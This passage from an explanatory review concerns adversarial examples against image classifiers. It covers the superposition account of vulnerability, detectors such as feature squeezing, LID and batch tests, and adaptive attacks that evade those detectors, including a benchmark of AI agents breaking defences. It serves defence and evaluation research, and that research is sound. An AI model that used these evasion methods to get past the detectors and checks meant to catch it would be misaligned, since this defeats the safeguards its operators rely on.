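where h is the layer's output. The sum is interference, a false signal from the other features. Take 100 features in 20 dimensions, with overlaps vⱼ·vᵢ of 0.2 in size. On a normal image, three other active features might add or subtract at most 0.6, and the network can learn to ignore small signals. An attacker can instead move each of the other 99 features by just 0.05, choosing every sign so that the contributions add up. The total is 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.99, almost as if feature j were fully present.

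Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active, because a network stores more features when each is active less often. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but dipped where features lined up in opposite pairs. Making the networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced superposition. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones.

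The researchers then examined versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, adversarially trained with different limits on how much an attack could change an image. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features in a large dictionary. Reconstruction was more accurate for more robust networks, which suggests that they have less superposition. PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

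Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed. Their evidence from real networks therefore shows only how superposition changes with robustness. They could think of no other reason why robust networks would be easier to reconstruct, but the work of Ilyas and colleagues provides one. Adversarial training may make a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. Lower superposition would then be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause.

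Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted individual attacks. In their toy task, a network identifies which of several classes has the most evidence in its input. The correct answer can be recomputed after every attack, so no invalid inputs count as successes. They used the overlaps between class directions to calculate the perturbation that should work best. PGD found almost the same one, with a similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the network had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

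Another experiment tested whether attacks transfer between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern linked all the inputs, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Real photographs contain many such correlations, which may be one reason why attacks transfer between separately trained models.

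The results on real images support the superposition explanation less well. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When the ten classes shared two dimensions, the overlaps predicted well how an attack would affect the classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. But robust accuracy at 2/255 changed little, from 11.5% with two dimensions to 13.8% with ten. As a share of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, it was lower with ten dimensions (about 15%) than with two (about 20%). Superposition in that layer influenced the form of the attacks but not how often they succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

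The implications for larger models are unclear. In the toy task, with four classes per dimension, increasing the number of dimensions from two to five raised robust accuracy from 11.1% to 33.5%. But larger networks also learn more features, and Stevinson and colleagues expect superposition to persist as models grow. If superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, a robust network would need to be larger than an ordinary one to store the same number of features.

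### Which explanations conflict

Several of these explanations can be true together. The interference sum is a linear calculation over stored features instead of pixels, so superposition might explain why training produces the exploitable weights that Goodfellow and colleagues take as given. The data explanation concerns a shortage of training images, while the smoothness explanation concerns a shortage of parameters. With four times as many images and the same number of parameters, the minimum steepness doubles, so a network that needs more data may also need to be larger. One can test which shortage limits a particular model by varying the number of images and the number of parameters separately under adversarial training, as the studies in the later section on model size do.

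The data explanation conflicts more directly with the one based on non-robust features over whether ordinary training on unlimited images would produce a robust network. In the first simplified setting of Schmidt and colleagues it would, because the average of enough examples resists attack without adversarial training. In the cat and dog example, more images would only confirm the large weight on measurement B, so the network would still not be robust.

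The explanations based on superposition and non-robust features are the hardest to tell apart. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the feature itself. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the label. Both views are consistent with the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another, so a new network can still learn something from them.

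The most informative experiment would be to reduce superposition throughout a real classifier, without adversarial training or any change to its training images or clean accuracy, and then attack it. A large rise in robust accuracy would favour superposition as the explanation, while little or no rise would favour non-robust features. Nobody yet has a method for running this experiment. Widening the last layer was a partial attempt, and the result is evidence against superposition in that layer being the main cause, but the earlier layers may have had as much superposition as before.

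A more practical test would repeat the relabelling experiment with a second network that has little superposition. If the perturbations mostly reflect how the first network arranged its features, the second network should learn little from them that works on clean images. It should learn about as much as any other network if the perturbations contain patterns from the images themselves. The experiments by Li and colleagues do not settle this, because a new training method can change both which patterns a network uses and how it stores them.

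## What detecting an adversarial image means, and how detectors work

Whatever makes networks vulnerable, a defender can try to turn attacked images away instead of classifying them correctly. A detector gives each image x a suspicion score s(x) and compares it with a threshold τ (tau). Together with a classifier f, it returns

f(x) if s(x) ≤ τ, and "reject" if s(x) > τ.

A classifier with a detector has one extra possible output, which is to reject the image. An attacker therefore needs an image that gets the wrong label and also scores below the detector's threshold. The right response to a rejection depends on the system, and a car in heavy traffic has no easy one. For other systems, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) suggest in *Feature Squeezing* that an online service could exclude the sender and that an autonomous drone could return to its base.

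### Flagging, recovering and noticing the unfamiliar

Detecting an adversarial image means noticing that someone has tampered with it, which a detector can do without knowing what the image really shows. A system can also recover the correct label from a tampered image without noticing the attack. For example, Xu and colleagues smoothed CIFAR-10 images by replacing each pixel with the median of a small window. The smoothing raised accuracy on attacked images from about 2% to 77% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 95% to 89%, but it did not flag any images as attacked.

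Some systems flag anything unfamiliar. Such a system should flag a photograph of a teapot sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no class for teapots, even though nobody has altered the picture. But it may miss an adversarial example whose representation inside the network resembles that of an ordinary member of the wrong class. Many of the detectors below measure unfamiliarity and treat it as a sign of attack, so harmless changes in the incoming images can trigger them too.

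### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUC

The detection rate is the share of attacked images that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an image raises both rates, so neither means much alone. For example, a detector that flags every image has a detection rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%.

The AUC sums up performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that a busy system needs. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 95% catches about 75% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 50% at 1% and 22% at 0.1%.

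### Why most alarms can be false

If one image in 1,000 is attacked, a detector that catches 93% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate will raise mostly false alarms. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are attacked, and the detector flags 93 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean images, which is 4,995. Only 93 of its 5,088 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct.

In general, if p is the share of images that are attacked, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

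pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Researchers often use such balanced sets, which is one reason published results look better than those of a deployed system would. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct.

Because most real inputs are harmless, Xu and colleagues set their detection threshold so that at most 5% of clean images exceeded it, rather than choosing the threshold that gave the best accuracy on their balanced data. This makes the false alarm rate explicit, but 5% is still far too high for a system that sees few attacks.

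The problem is less severe if the defender can link images to a sender. A user who submits 20 clean images would set off one false alarm on average, while an attacker who submits 20 altered ones would set off about 19 alarms if the 93% rate applied to every attempt. Xu and colleagues also point out that flagging failed attacks is useful because it can reveal an attacker who is still searching for an image that works. An attacker who prepares the image on a surrogate model and submits it once leaves no such pattern.

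### Low confidence

One might expect a network to be less sure of an attacked image than of a clean one. Its stated confidence is a poor guide, though, as the panda example showed. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured uncertainty differently, using dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Their method works as follows:

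1. Leave dropout on after training, so that different units are missing on each run.
2. Pass the same image through the network 50 times.
3. Measure how much the 50 sets of probabilities vary.
4. Treat high variation as suspicious.

This can catch an image close to the border between two classes, where a small disturbance changes the answer. It works badly if the attacker keeps pushing the image past the border. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained a dropout detector on one-step attacks against a CIFAR-10 network. They then tested it on 50 steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start. The AUC was 2.65%, so the detector almost always ranked the attacked image as less suspicious than the clean one.

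This is probably because the attack had pushed the images so far into the wrong class that the network's answer hardly changed when half its units were missing. When Ma and colleagues trained the detector on the same attack instead, its AUC was 97%. Unusually low uncertainty is therefore also a warning sign, but only if the defender knows to look for it.

### Comparing answers before and after a mild change

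Smoothing a clean photograph slightly should leave a good classifier's answer alone. An adversarial change depends on precise pixel values, so the same smoothing may undo it. Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, looks for this difference:

1. Run the classifier on the image and record its probabilities.
2. Make several simplified copies, for example with fewer colour levels or with each pixel replaced by the median of its neighbours.
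3. Run the classifier on each copy.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original ones. The total lies between 0 and 2.
5. Flag the image if the largest total exceeds the threshold.

If the classifier returns 90% "cat" and 10% "dog" for the original but 15% "cat" and 85% "dog" for a smoothed copy, each probability changes by 0.75, for a total of 1.5. The threshold for the best set of filters on CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the detector would flag this image.

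At a false-alarm rate of around 5%, the best combinations of filters caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. These averages depend heavily on the mix of attacks. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught all of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attacks, but only 55% of BIM attacks and 21% of one-step attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the model, which is probably why a mild filter reverses it so easily.

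A stronger filter can make detection worse. Xu and colleagues reduced each CIFAR-10 colour to two levels, which changed the classifier's answers on so many clean images that the researchers had to set the threshold at 1.9997, and the detection rate fell to 1.3%. All these detection rates come from fixed attacks, made without regard to the detector.

A recent method related to feature squeezing covers part of the image instead of smoothing it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across a CIFAR-10 image and run the classifier at each position. They calculate the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, and average it over all positions. Entropy is 0 when one class gets all the probability and 3.32 when all ten classes get equal probability. Their default threshold of 0.1 is strict.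 If the remaining probability all goes to one other class, 99% confidence gives an entropy of 0.08 and 98% gives 0.14. The method therefore measures low confidence as well as sensitivity to change.

Li and colleagues report accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their published precision and detection figures for a 7-by-7-pixel square. JSMA is an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. All figures are percentages.

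| Attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97 | 5 | 96 |
| PGD | 75 | 23 | 76 |
| BIM | 81 | 56 | 62.5 |

Even these figures are higher than a real defender could expect, because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best result, while a defender would not know which attack was coming. The attacks were also not adapted to evade the detector. BIM was the hardest attack to detect, as it was for the detector based on dropout.

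They also conclude that their method is a better defence than adversarial training by comparing its 76% for PGD with a figure of about 47%, but the two numbers measure different things. An adversarially trained network must pick the right label out of ten, while the detector only has to separate attacked images from clean ones, and random guessing would score 50% on that task.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of detector works better with a more accurate classifier. The detector was 62% accurate against PGD with an 18-layer network that classified about 81% of clean images correctly, and 76% accurate with a network of the same design that classified 96% correctly. With a 50-layer network that classified 79% correctly, the detector was 73% accurate, so depth may also have helped. A more accurate classifier is more confident about clean images when part of them is hidden, which makes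 attacked images stand out more. These networks are small, and each comparison used only a few hundred images.

### Distance from clean data inside the network

Some detectors compare an image's internal features, the list of numbers at one of the network's layers, with those of clean training images. If an attack has made the network label a dog "cat", the image may still lie some way from the real cats. Feinman and colleagues measured this with a density estimate. For an image x with predicted label t, they calculated

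K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

where φ gives the features at the last hidden layer, the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of class t, and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. A low K means that few training images of that class are nearby. They combined this with the dropout measure and reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, and between 85% and 93% across their datasets. The clean side of the test included images with random noise as large as the attacks, so the detector could not succeed just by spotting noise. All the attacks targeted only the classifier.

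The Mahalanobis distance, which Li and colleagues trace in this field to a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues, also takes account of how much each feature normally varies. Its square is

(φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ),

where μ is the average feature list of a class and Σ is here the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Suppose that cats differ from one another by about 1 unit in one direction but only 0.1 in another. An image half a unit from the average is unremarkable in the first direction, but in the other it is five times the usual spread away.

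Ma and colleagues instead counted how many independent directions the nearby data seem to fill. On a flat sheet, doubling the distance from a point takes in four times as many neighbours. In ten dimensions it takes in 1,024 times as many. They estimated the local intrinsic dimensionality from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)].

With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimated dimensionality is about 1.4. With neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4, it is about 7.1, because in high dimensions most neighbours lie near the outer edge of the region. Clean images vary in relatively few ways, whereas an attacker can change every pixel value independently, so attacked images should have higher dimensionality. Ma and colleagues give two examples with the same density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but the normal one has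 a dimensionality of 1.53 and the adversarial one 4.36.

Their detector calculated this value at every layer, comparing each image with a random batch of 100 clean ones, and used logistic regression to combine the results. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 98.9% against a Carlini–Wagner-type attack, compared with 93.8% for density and dropout together, but only 82.4% against one-step attacks. These scores come from fixed attacks. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, then found the measure ineffective when the adversarial examples came from another model. This is a serious gap because such transfer attacks are a practical way to attack a closed model.

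A simpler approach is to train a second network to distinguish clean features from attacked ones. Feinman and colleagues object that a 2017 version by Metzen and colleagues learns only from the attacks its designers thought of, which may be a small fraction of the possible attacks.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *PROTEGO*, applied this idea to vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. A mechanism called attention repeatedly updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others. One extra token gathers information from the whole image, and the network bases its answer on that token. The detector passes this token's values after attention through a single linear layer trained on clean and attacked images.

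On ImageNet, with three pretrained transformers and six attacks, the method's AUC ranged from 92.5% to 100%, while local intrinsic dimensionality scored between 62% and 90% on the same tests. Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that all their scores exceed 95%, but two do not. Three of the six attacks used a budget of about 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, which probably made them easier to detect. Wu and colleagues state that the method withstands adaptive attacks, but all six attacks they report are fixed. They acknowledge that their detectors do not transfer well between models.

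### Statistical tests on batches

One attacked image may look only slightly unusual, but a group of them can differ clearly from a group of clean images. Grosse and colleagues applied statistical tests to adversarial examples in 2017. Most later work compared the average features of two groups, according to Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, who argue that this misses much of the evidence because attacks also change how features vary. Their detector, published in June 2026, works in five steps:

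1. Keep a reference set of clean images and collect a batch of incoming ones.
2. Compare how widely the features of the two groups are spread.
3. Add random noise to each image many times, and compare how the features in each group respond.
4. Combine the two differences into one score.
5. Shuffle the images between the groups at random, recalculate the score many times, and flag the batch if the real score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

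If the incoming images are clean and come from the same source as the reference set, the shuffling guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per batch. The other detectors described here have no such guarantee.

On a CIFAR-10 network attacked with PGD at 4/255, the method flagged every batch of ten attacked images, while the best earlier method flagged 75%. Real traffic would mix attacked images with clean ones, which makes detection much harder. Zhou and colleagues tested mixed batches using PGD at 8/255 and a reference set of 100 images. The table gives the percentage of batches flagged. False alarms alone would produce about 5%.

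| Share of batch attacked | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0 | 88.9 | 96.1 |
| 5% | 15.0 | 31.9 | 39.6 |
| 2% | 5.0 | 9.4 | 11.1 |

When 1% of the images were attacked, batches of 1,000 were flagged only 6.7% of the time. Enlarging the batch helps less and less because the reference set stays the same size. For n reference images and m incoming ones, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m). With n at 100, this is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. Zhou and colleagues calculate that when the attacked share halves, detection requires roughly four times the effective sample size.

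If one image in 1,000 is attacked, about 95% of 50-image batches contain no attacked image. The method therefore works much better against a burst of attacks, such as thousands of queries from one sender, than against a single prepared image. An alarm also does not show which images were attacked, although Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the images in the batch by how much each contributes to the score.

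The test checks whether two groups of images differ for any reason. When Zhou and colleagues ran it on clean images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same classes, one measure flagged 7.8% of batches and the other 9.8%, instead of the expected 5%. Raising the threshold corrected this, and the test still caught more than 99% of batches made up entirely of PGD images. The results above come from fixed attacks. Zhou and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which reduced detection, especially in small batches.

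### Disagreement between models or tasks

A car's vision system often performs several tasks on the same picture, and an attack may disturb them in different ways. In 2022 Klingner and colleagues looked for attacks by comparing the edges of objects in two outputs, one that labels every pixel and one that estimates depth. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, published in August 2026 by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit of the chip company Qualcomm, is a newer version of this method. It compares object detection, which draws a box around each object, with instance segmentation, which traces each object's outline.

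They count two findings as a match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough, for example by 50% of their combined area. They calculate the share of each model's findings that have a match, and the consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two shares. If one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight, and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. They flag the image as attacked if the score is below the threshold.

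Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving photographs, attacking one model of each pair at a time with PGD at 16/255. Every pair had an AUC above 85%, and the best reached 99.9%. The detector performed better as the attack grew stronger, so these scores may overstate how well it detects fainter changes.

Pairs of models with similar designs worked best, even though an attack on one easily fooled the other. An attack on one object detector reduced its score on a standard accuracy measure from 30.2 to 0.18, and that of a similar segmentation model from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two models then produced different numbers of false objects, with different labels and sizes, so their outputs no longer matched. Similar models also agreed more on clean images, which left more room for agreement to fall under attack.

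Even a very good detector of this kind would need an extremely low false-alarm rate on the road. The system processes 20 images a second, or 72,000 an hour, so a rate of 0.1% would produce 72 false alarms an hour. A car could wait for several suspicious frames in a row before reacting, but neighbouring frames are so similar that false alarms on them are likely to occur together. The 99.9% figure also comes from fixed attacks that were not designed to keep the two outputs consistent, although the AUC was still about 95% in one test where the attacker did try to do this.

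## Testing detectors against attackers who know about them

An attack aimed only at the classifier searches for any image that gets the wrong label, whether or not the image looks normal in other respects. A detector can therefore score well by recognising the side effects of one search method. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes two of these side effects. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the border between two classes, where a little noise can change the answer back. PGD keeps optimising and ends with abnormally high confidence. A detector that looks for both extremes will catch both attacks, but clean images lie between the extremes, so an attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image in that range that still gets the wrong label.

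Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive if it is designed after the defence is fully specified, uses knowledge of that defence, and is restricted only by the agreed limits on what an attacker can see and change. If the defenders later modify the system, they need a new adaptive attack on the new version. In a reply included in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), however, the designers of a defence called Sabre said they had taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the most suitable attack for each image. They had left attacks designed against Sabre itself for future work.

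### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven recent papers against three kinds of attacker: one who is unaware of the detector, one who knows its type but not its weights, and one who knows everything. All three used versions of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack to try to make the classifier output a chosen wrong label. Several detection methods relied on principal components, the directions in which images vary, ranked from most to least variation.

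| What the method used | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knew everything |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeded, with changes 10% larger |
| A second network reading the image | 98% accurate on MNIST | Always succeeded, with changes 13% larger |
| A second network reading an inner layer | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded with changes 34% larger |
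| Principal components of the pixels | Worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded by leaving the minor components alone |
| A classifier that reads only the main components | No separate test | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | False-alarm rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 | No test needed |
| A statistical comparison of two batches | Missed batches of 100 MNIST and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | No test needed |
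| Density of nearby training images | Worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on MNIST with changes 86% larger |
| Disagreement under dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded 98% of the time, with changes 80% larger on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeded with no larger change |

Carlini and Wagner judged six of the ten detectors much less effective than believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. The density method of Feinman and colleagues failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the attacked images looked more typical of their new class than the original images did of their own class. The pixel-component method had relied on a quirk of MNIST. The digits are centered, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the attack had given them small nonzero values.

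The dropout detector was the hardest to beat. The first adaptive attack on it failed because the attack's objective varied too much in scale for gradient descent to optimise, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner then looked for images that got the target label from many versions of the network, each with different units switched off. 98% of these attacks succeeded, so the first attack's failure had made the defence look stronger than it was.

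Keeping the detector's weights secret gave little protection. For the method with an extra class, Carlini and Wagner trained the attacker's copy on one half of the MNIST training data and the defender's copy on the other. Images made on the attacker's copy fooled the defender's 98% of the time. The changes to the images were only 4% larger than those needed to transfer between two undefended networks.

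They advised designers of new detectors to test against strong many-step attacks and on harder images than MNIST, and to show that an attacker who knows about the detector also fails. They also asked researchers to publish detection rates together with false-alarm rates, preferably including the detection rate at 1% false alarms, and to release their code, which was missing for seven of the ten methods.

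### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Researchers adopted much of this advice. According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and broke all of them using techniques that were already well known. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind these defences replied and confirmed the results.

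Several of the thirteen defenses worked by rejecting suspicious images. One of them, *The Odds are Odd*, added random noise to an image and checked how the class scores moved. It claimed a detection rate of 71% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its class scores matched those of a clean image from another class. The classifier got every altered image wrong, and the detector caught 17% of them, or 10% with a more elaborate version of the attack. When the attack also allowed for the noise, the detector caught none, though it still flagged some clean images by mistake.

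A second detector gave each class its own adversarially trained network to confirm or reject the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers had done everything right and at first expected it to withstand their attacks. But the designers' own adaptive attack was flawed because it tried to fool the network for every wrong class, when an attacker needs to fool only the network for the class the classifier returns. A corrected attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Even the better version did worse than plain adversarial training.

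This kind of wasted effort is common in attacks with two goals. Most of them maximise a single sum,

L(f(x′), y) − λ·s(x′),

where L is the classifier's loss, s is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much evading the detector counts. Zhou and colleagues tested their batch detector with a sum of this form, giving both parts equal weight. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain that the search can overshoot on one goal and miss the other. If the detector's threshold is 0.5, lowering the suspicion score from 0.5 to 0.1 gains the attacker nothing, but it uses up budget that could have changed the label. They instead work on one goal at a time, switching according to whether the classifier is already fooled, and choose steps that disturb the other goal as little as possible.

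This method reduced four more published detectors to an AUC below 50%, while the classifiers' accuracy fell to zero. One of the four was a honeypot, a network with deliberately planted weaknesses that attacks tend to find and that leave a recognisable trace. The honeypot's AUC was 99.4% against the one-step attack, and its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate. The new attack succeeded 100% of the time within the same budget, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

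None of these attacks should be adopted as a standard test. Tramèr and colleagues note that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to block it. An attack adapted to one detector is no longer adaptive when it is reused on a newer one. AutoAttack can't serve as the standard test either, because it does not apply directly to systems that reject images.

### A detector that compares images with text prompts

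A detector for CLIP-style models, published in October 2026, illustrates how much a score can depend on the test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, start from the fact that an attacker usually changes how well an image matches a few captions, such as "a photo of a cat". The attack may leave an odd pattern in how the image matches other text. Their detector looks for such patterns as follows:

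1. Measure the image's similarity to 70 general prompts in seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant.
2. For each category, record the total of the positive similarities, the average, the spread and the maximum. This gives 28 features.
3. Add 15 more features. Two describe how evenly the similarity is spread over the categories, and eight describe whether prompts with related meanings get similar values. Two measure how far the two strongest categories are from their usual pattern on clean images, two measure how much the results change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast, and one is the length of the image's embedding.
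4. Pass the 43 features to a small network trained to separate clean images from attacked ones.

One of the eight features about related prompts is the sum of Aᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)² over all linked pairs of prompts, where sᵢ is the image's similarity to prompt i and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between prompts i and j. If the prompts "dog" and "puppy" have a link of strength 1, the pair adds 0.0001 to the sum for an image with similarities of 0.30 and 0.29, and 0.04 for an image with similarities of 0.30 and 0.10.

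The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The flow attack bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours.

| Attack | Fixed | Aware of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9 | 82.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.6 | 78.6 |
| Flow | 99.9 | 76.9 |

The right-hand column averages 79.3%. Four older detectors, which measure distance or density among the image embeddings, had means between 65.6% and 69.3% under the same protocol. The two columns come from separate experiments with their own data splits and sample sizes, so the 16-point drop for PGD is only a rough indication of what the attacker gains from knowing the detector. A drop of that size still matters a great deal in practice. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a detector with an AUC of 98.9% catches about 94% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, while one with an AUC of 82.4% catches about 37%.

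Even 82.4% may be too high, because readers can't judge how strong the attack was. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say little about the second protocol except that it included detector-aware optimisation. They don't report the weight given to each goal or the share of attacked images that fooled the classifier.

### GraphRectify and signature-guided training

The same two researchers tested two other detectors in the autumn of 2026. One of them, *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), is for operators who replace their classifier. A detector that reads one network's inner features is unlikely to work on another's, and when the researchers moved detectors to new networks unchanged, the average AUC was 30%, much worse than guessing. GraphRectify condenses four stages of a network into four lists of numbers and learns how the lists relate to one another in clean and attacked images. For a new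 network, it keeps the learned relations and trains small corrections that make the new lists fit them.

Its average AUC under four detector-aware attacks was 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. At a fixed threshold, it was right 71% of the time. The simplest attack evaded it best. The AUC was 83.6% under the one-step attack, 87.4% under PGD with 20 steps and 91.2% under a more elaborate attack with 100 steps. That order is one of the warning signs of gradient masking described earlier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, attributes it in many cases to a faulty many-step attack.

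A possible milder explanation is that the extra steps went into fooling the classifier more thoroughly, which AUC would not show because it measures only how well the images evade the detector. The attacks gave both goals a weight of 1 throughout, which can lead to the wasted effort that Bryniarski and colleagues describe. Under either explanation, a better attack would probably lower the 87.7%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far themselves recommend stronger adaptive tests.

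The most informative of the three tests is in *Learning to Verify* (2026), by Vashagh and Razavi-Far. The paper's defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a verifier, a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier. The verifier trains on images made to fool both networks and learns to give them their original labels. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer. Detectors had been trained on attacks aimed at them before, and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) described this training as a game between attacker and defender.

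The new element is the "signature", a record of the inner activity typical of each class. The attacks used in training are also made to imitate the signature of their target class, which should make them harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, the verifier's AUC was 79.1% under a detector-aware PGD attack at 8/255. With thresholds set for about 5% false alarms, 57% of the successful attacks went undetected. Under an L2 attack, 96% did, but its budget of 3.0 was six times the usual one for CIFAR-10.

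Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without training on adaptive attacks, the AUC in a single CIFAR-10 run fell from 81.7% to 1.0%. Without the signatures, the average AUC rose from 79.1% to 83.2%. The protection came from the adaptive training, although the signatures made the verifier more accurate on clean images.

The same experiments cast doubt on the October scores for the prompt-based detector. When the attack targeted four older kinds of detector directly, their AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to between 0.6% and 3.0%, so almost every attacked image looked less suspicious than a clean one. A simplified Mahalanobis detector scored 0.6%, compared with 69.3% for a Mahalanobis detector in the October comparison. The networks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the October attack was much weaker. A stronger attack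 might also have lowered the prompt-based detector's score well below 82.4%.

### Whether a detector raises the attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that a detector is useful even if a determined attacker can beat it, as long as it makes attacks harder. Results for the dropout detector give this some support. Carlini and Wagner needed changes about five times as large to beat it on CIFAR-10, and considered it the only one of the ten not completely broken. The larger changes were still invisible on CIFAR-10 but nearly noticeable on MNIST.

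The best way to show that a detector makes attacks harder would be to compare the smallest image change that fools the classifier alone with the smallest that fools the classifier and evades the detector, using equally strong attacks for both. If the attacker can only submit images, testers could count the submissions and rejections before the first success. They could also measure computing time, but it has not been much of an obstacle so far. The attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet, using one graphics processor.

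Expert labour may be the larger expense, since Tramèr and colleagues insist that people must design each adaptive attack by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measured how well AI agents could do this work. The best agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in code released by researchers. Current agents would probably do better than these figures from March 2025. The labour is needed only once per defence, because anyone can reuse a published attack.

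The comparison should also include the defender's computing time and false alarms. The prompt-based detector takes about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a simple check of the classifier's confidence, and every detector rejects some clean images.

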